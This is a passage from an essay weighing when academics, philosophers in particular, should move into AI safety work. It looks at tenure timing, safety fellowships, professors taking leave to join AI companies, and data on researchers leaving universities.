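Two other inputs matter as much as the forecasts. If the assistant professor in the first row can give half their effort to safety before tenure, the value of waiting rises from 0.38 to about 0.61, roughly level with pivoting. A philosopher hired to work on AI may be able to split their effort this way. If work after tenure is worth only half as much, because the professor is exhausted or has lost interest, the value of waiting under long timelines falls from 0.71 to 0.43.

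The model assigns a successful pivot the same value in 2026 as in 2032. This ignores six extra years of work and makes waiting look better than it is. The model also assigns failure a value of zero, which may be about right for someone who resigns and can't return to academia, but is too low for someone who tries a new topic and returns to the old one.

The assumption of a constant yearly risk is also doubtful. Someone might think AI has a 50% chance of transforming research within three years, but that otherwise the change is decades away. The chance that their work still matters after six years is then close to 50%, and the value of waiting in the table's first row becomes about 0.56.

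The model also doesn't account for growth in the field. A tenfold loss of value per decade means halving about every three years, so m = 3 could describe the first reader's estimate without any forecast of AI. Someone who expects both short timelines and crowding should use an even smaller m. The model also leaves out salary, family and enjoyment of the work, which will decide the matter for many people.

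### The chance that a pivot fails

The hardest input to estimate may be q. One analysis of AI safety career advice, posted on an effective altruism forum, uses the example of Alice, an imaginary software engineer in her mid-thirties who has saved enough to spend six months looking for a safety job. Whether she should try depends on her chance of success with each application, which depends on how many other people apply and how good they are. She can't see either, and the author could find no data on them.

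Sending more applications helps Alice less than it seems to, because if her skills don't suit the first job, they probably don't suit the second. And if she gets a job that the runner-up would have done nearly as well, most of the good would have happened without her.

Advisers don't have the missing data either. If a few candidates are vastly better than the rest, it makes sense to encourage many people to apply, because that helps to find them. If most candidates are about equally good, each extra applicant adds little and gives up months of other useful work. In one version of the model, the best number of applicants for the field was about 11,600, but individuals still had reason to apply until there were about 178,000. The inputs were invented, so these figures aren't evidence of the field's actual size, but they show that advice can be sensible for each person who follows it and still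 draw in far too many people.

Beard's guide has a related problem. He reports that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety followed the guide's steps. This leaves out people who followed the steps and didn't find work, so readers can't use it to estimate q.

The analysis is mainly about mid-career professionals, who have the most to give up. A professor who resigns is in much the same position as Alice, while a doctoral student has less to lose. For an academic who changes topic, q is the chance of doing useful work on the new subject, and writing one paper gives them some evidence about that chance. Someone who wants to leave can apply for a few jobs before resigning. Another suggestion in the analysis is to apply for a career transition grant and keep the current job if the funder says no.

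## Moving by fellowship, leave or resignation

An academic who wants to work on AI safety can often try it without waiting for tenure or resigning. Some philosophers have held fellowships of a few months, some professors have taken leave to join AI companies, and a few people work for a company and a university at once.

### Fellowships

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran a fellowship for philosophers from January to August 2023. Its job advertisement, *Research Fellow*, offered eight full-time places, each with a $60,000 grant and $20,000 for housing. Applicants needed a philosophy PhD or a place on a PhD programme, and the Center encouraged professors to apply. Applicants didn't need to know anything about AI, because the Center had planned its introductory training for beginners.

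Grants and housing for eight people come to $640,000. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to support the fellowship. That grant also paid for a workshop on making AI systems harder to fool and for competition prizes at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, so it isn't the cost of the fellowship alone.

When the Center announced the programme online, one person replied that they were interested but unsure about taking seven months off from a PhD that year, and asked whether the fellowship would run again. The organisers said they would be excited to repeat it if the first round went well. They also said fellows would have to do any unrelated research in their free time. A junior professor would face the same problem of seven months away from their usual research, though the discussion was not about tenure.

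The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* reports that the fellows produced eighteen original papers, four of which were in journals or accepted by October of that year. Jacqueline Harding's paper on how to tell what a language model represents went to the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, which any philosophy department would respect. Elliott Thornley drafted a paper on the shutdown problem, the difficulty of building a capable AI system that will let people switch it off. Philosophy journals are slow, so fellows had probably begun some of this work before they arrived. Still, a tenure committee can count papers like these in the usual way.

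Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini was an untenured assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*. He and another fellow, Simon Goldstein, published a paper in *AI & Society* arguing that language agents, AI systems that use a language model to plan and act, make a catastrophe less likely. He also co-edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which gave other philosophers a respected place to publish on the subject. He did this while he still had a university post, years before he would have started if he had followed the advice to get tenure first.

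Frank Hong was between jobs, with a PhD from the University of Southern California and a postdoc at Hong Kong University about to start, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Frank Hong*. He researched how to justify human survival if AI systems could benefit far more than people from the same resources. With a paid fellowship, a postdoc who spends time learning a new field has a job, and perhaps a paper, to put on a CV instead of a gap.

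A third philosopher from the Center, Robert Long, now directs Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing that matters morally, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026).

We can't tell from these careers how much difference the fellowship made. The Center chose people with exceptional research ability who already wanted to spend seven months on AI safety, and some of them would probably have moved into the field anyway.

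The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) advertised a shorter programme, which ran from 1 June to 21 August 2026 and paid $25,000 plus travel. Professors of any rank could apply, as could anyone who had a PhD or law degree or was studying for one. The subjects were economics, law, international relations and neighbouring fields such as political philosophy, so a metaphysician would have had to make a case for being included. Most American professors don't teach in those months, so an assistant professor could have gone without asking for leave. Fellows only had to produce initial results that they could later develop into something like a journal article.

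### Tenured professors who joined companies

Ben Levinstein, a tenured philosopher at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, worked at Anthropic while on leave, then decided to stay. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* announced his departure and asked whether a tenured philosopher had ever left for an AI company before. One reader suggested Joshua Cohen, who went from Stanford to Apple's internal university, if Apple counted as an AI company in 2014.

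Another reader pointed to Lisa Miracchi Titus, who works on AI policy at Meta, and said she had given up tenure at the University of Denver. The philosopher Frances Egan, commenting at Daily Nous, said she had been a tenured associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Both may be right if she moved from one to the other before joining Meta, and on either account she left a tenured post.

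Harvey Lederman announced in July 2026 that he was joining Anthropic "to work on alignment and character". He had been on leave from the University of Texas and teaching at New York University, and said he would continue to do so.

That same month, Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematics professor at the University of Toronto, won the most prestigious award in his subject. Minutes later, he told a press conference that he was about to join OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). He is on leave from Toronto. Tsimerman made his name in pure mathematics, so his career comes closest to the path that the tenure-first advice recommends, which is to do years of conventional research and then change subject completely. It worked for him, but very few people reach the top of their field by 38, as he did.

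### Why tenure makes leave safer

A leave of absence insures a tenured professor against a failed move. The university agrees to keep the post open for a fixed period, often a year or two, and because the post has no end date, the professor can return to it without another review. They would therefore lose much less from a failed move than was assumed in the worked example.

An assistant professor may be able to take leave too, but comes back to a temporary contract and a tenure review. Unless the university stops the tenure clock and the reviewers make allowances, time at a company that publishes little could hurt the tenure case more than time spent on an unfashionable topic. This is an advantage of getting tenure first, but mainly for people who want to work outside the university, since changing topic doesn't require leave.

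Academics with a post to return to can also quit the company more easily. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. A Lawfare article about him and two others who left argued that leaving was a serious sacrifice, because OpenAI was perhaps the best place to make progress on the problem they considered most important. Kokotajlo had no professorship to return to. A professor on leave who lost confidence in the company would lose the salary and the access to models, but could be teaching again within months.

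Leave doesn't protect a professor's freedom to publish while they work at the company. Brad Carson, a former university president who now chairs a political group backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers wouldn't let them publish. He didn't name the companies.

The prospect of a company job may also influence academics who haven't left. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, said that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. He thinks this can narrow what researchers study and which policies they recommend. He has publicly promised never to work for a big technology company, though he would accept money from AI companies through a third party.

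Some academics avoid the choice by keeping both jobs. The philosopher David Kinney was a visiting researcher at Google for just over a year while employed first at Yale and then at Washington University in St. Louis. Before ChatGPT, the leading company labs often let established academics keep a part-time university post, according to Fortune (2025), but professors disagree about whether these arrangements have become rarer. Holding both jobs is easier for a computer scientist whose students can work on related problems than for a philosopher with a heavy teaching load.

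### How many leave, and how many come back

The Atlantic made a rough count of more than 80 current and former professors at four leading AI companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. That is far more than the handful of philosophers whose moves have made news, but most of these professors probably don't work on safety.

Three of the best-known recent recruits are economists on leave from their universities. Google hired Alexander Imas, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Their research may help governments prepare for those effects, but it isn't mainly about preventing severe harm from AI. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, is a clearer case of moving for safety. She joined Google DeepMind because she wanted the data, computing power and budget that safety research on the most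 advanced models requires.

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. He said that once he had a company's research resources, he would find it very hard to go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students. The Information reported his comments, and *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (张) summarises that reporting in Chinese.

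Sarah Soule, who runs Stanford's business school, has said she worries about losing professors to AI companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Two of her professors, including Jones, are away this year. If universities start to see leave as the first step towards resignation, they may grant less of it, so someone who plans to get tenure in 2032 and then take leave can't be sure the option will still exist.

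The best data on returning to academia come from a March 2026 Becker Friedman Institute study. Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues matched people who had published academic papers to US employment records and followed about 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. About 70% of those who left academia were still in industry five years later, so some do return, but probably fewer than a third.

Most of the growth in departures came from younger researchers. The share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left in a year rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. At the 2021 rate, about a third would leave within six years, roughly the length of the tenure track. But the study counts people as researchers from their first paper, so some of these departures are PhD students finishing their degrees and taking ordinary jobs. It also counts anyone who works outside higher education as in industry, which would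 include someone at a safety nonprofit.

Akcigit and colleagues studied how leaving academia affects research by comparing people who moved to industry with people who moved between universities. After three years, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison would predict, and they were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. They earned 63% more and filed far more patents.

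Some of this lost output may be useful work that companies keep private. A safety researcher who improves the training of a widely used model could do more good than one who writes several papers about it. But hiring committees can't assess private work, so publishing less makes it harder to return to a university. The figures also end before ChatGPT's release, and they describe AI scientists. Computer science departments often value experience at a company, while philosophy departments have had little reason to.

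### Leaving without tenure

Several of the philosophers best known for work on AI never had tenure. Amanda Askell finished a PhD at New York University, went to OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, where she works on Claude's character. Joe Carlsmith, who has a doctorate from Oxford, worked at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic. Kokotajlo left a philosophy PhD for AI research organisations, then joined OpenAI, and now runs the AI Futures Project. If they had followed the advice to get tenure first, they might have got it only recently or still be waiting for it.

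Their success is weak evidence that others should do the same. They went into a small field early, and they are well known because the move worked out. In a comment on Daily Nous's list of philosophers at AI companies and related organisations, a reader about to finish a PhD in AI ethics and governance wrote that most of the company jobs they came across required programming skills they didn't have. People who look for such jobs and don't find them rarely appear in articles about philosophers and AI.

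People who waited are even harder to find. A philosopher who planned in 2016 to turn to AI safety after tenure, but lost interest once tenured, looks the same as a colleague who never considered it. So does one who failed to get tenure and left for an unrelated job. Tsimerman and Levinstein show that tenured professors can make the move, but without knowing how many people planned to do the same and didn't, we can't say whether waiting usually works.

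Koehler and MacAskill warn that philosophers who leave academia after the PhD struggle to return. AI researchers publish less after they join companies, which gives the warning some support, though that evidence comes from another discipline.

A few philosophers have returned to academia from industry. Tim O'Keefe spent a year after his PhD at Cycorp, a company that tried to build common sense into a computer with formal logic, and then had an academic career in ancient philosophy. Pak-Hang Wong, who works on the ethics of technology, returned to a university after some time in industry. A year away did O'Keefe's career no lasting harm, but his case is weak evidence of how someone would fare after five years at a company if they can't publish what they did there.

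The warning dates from 2019, when few philosophy departments were looking for people who knew about AI. Many now are, as Palmer found, and a philosopher who has worked on the most advanced models has experience few other applicants can offer. Publishing under their own name while away would give them a much better chance of returning, so it is worth asking about a company's publication rules before accepting a job.
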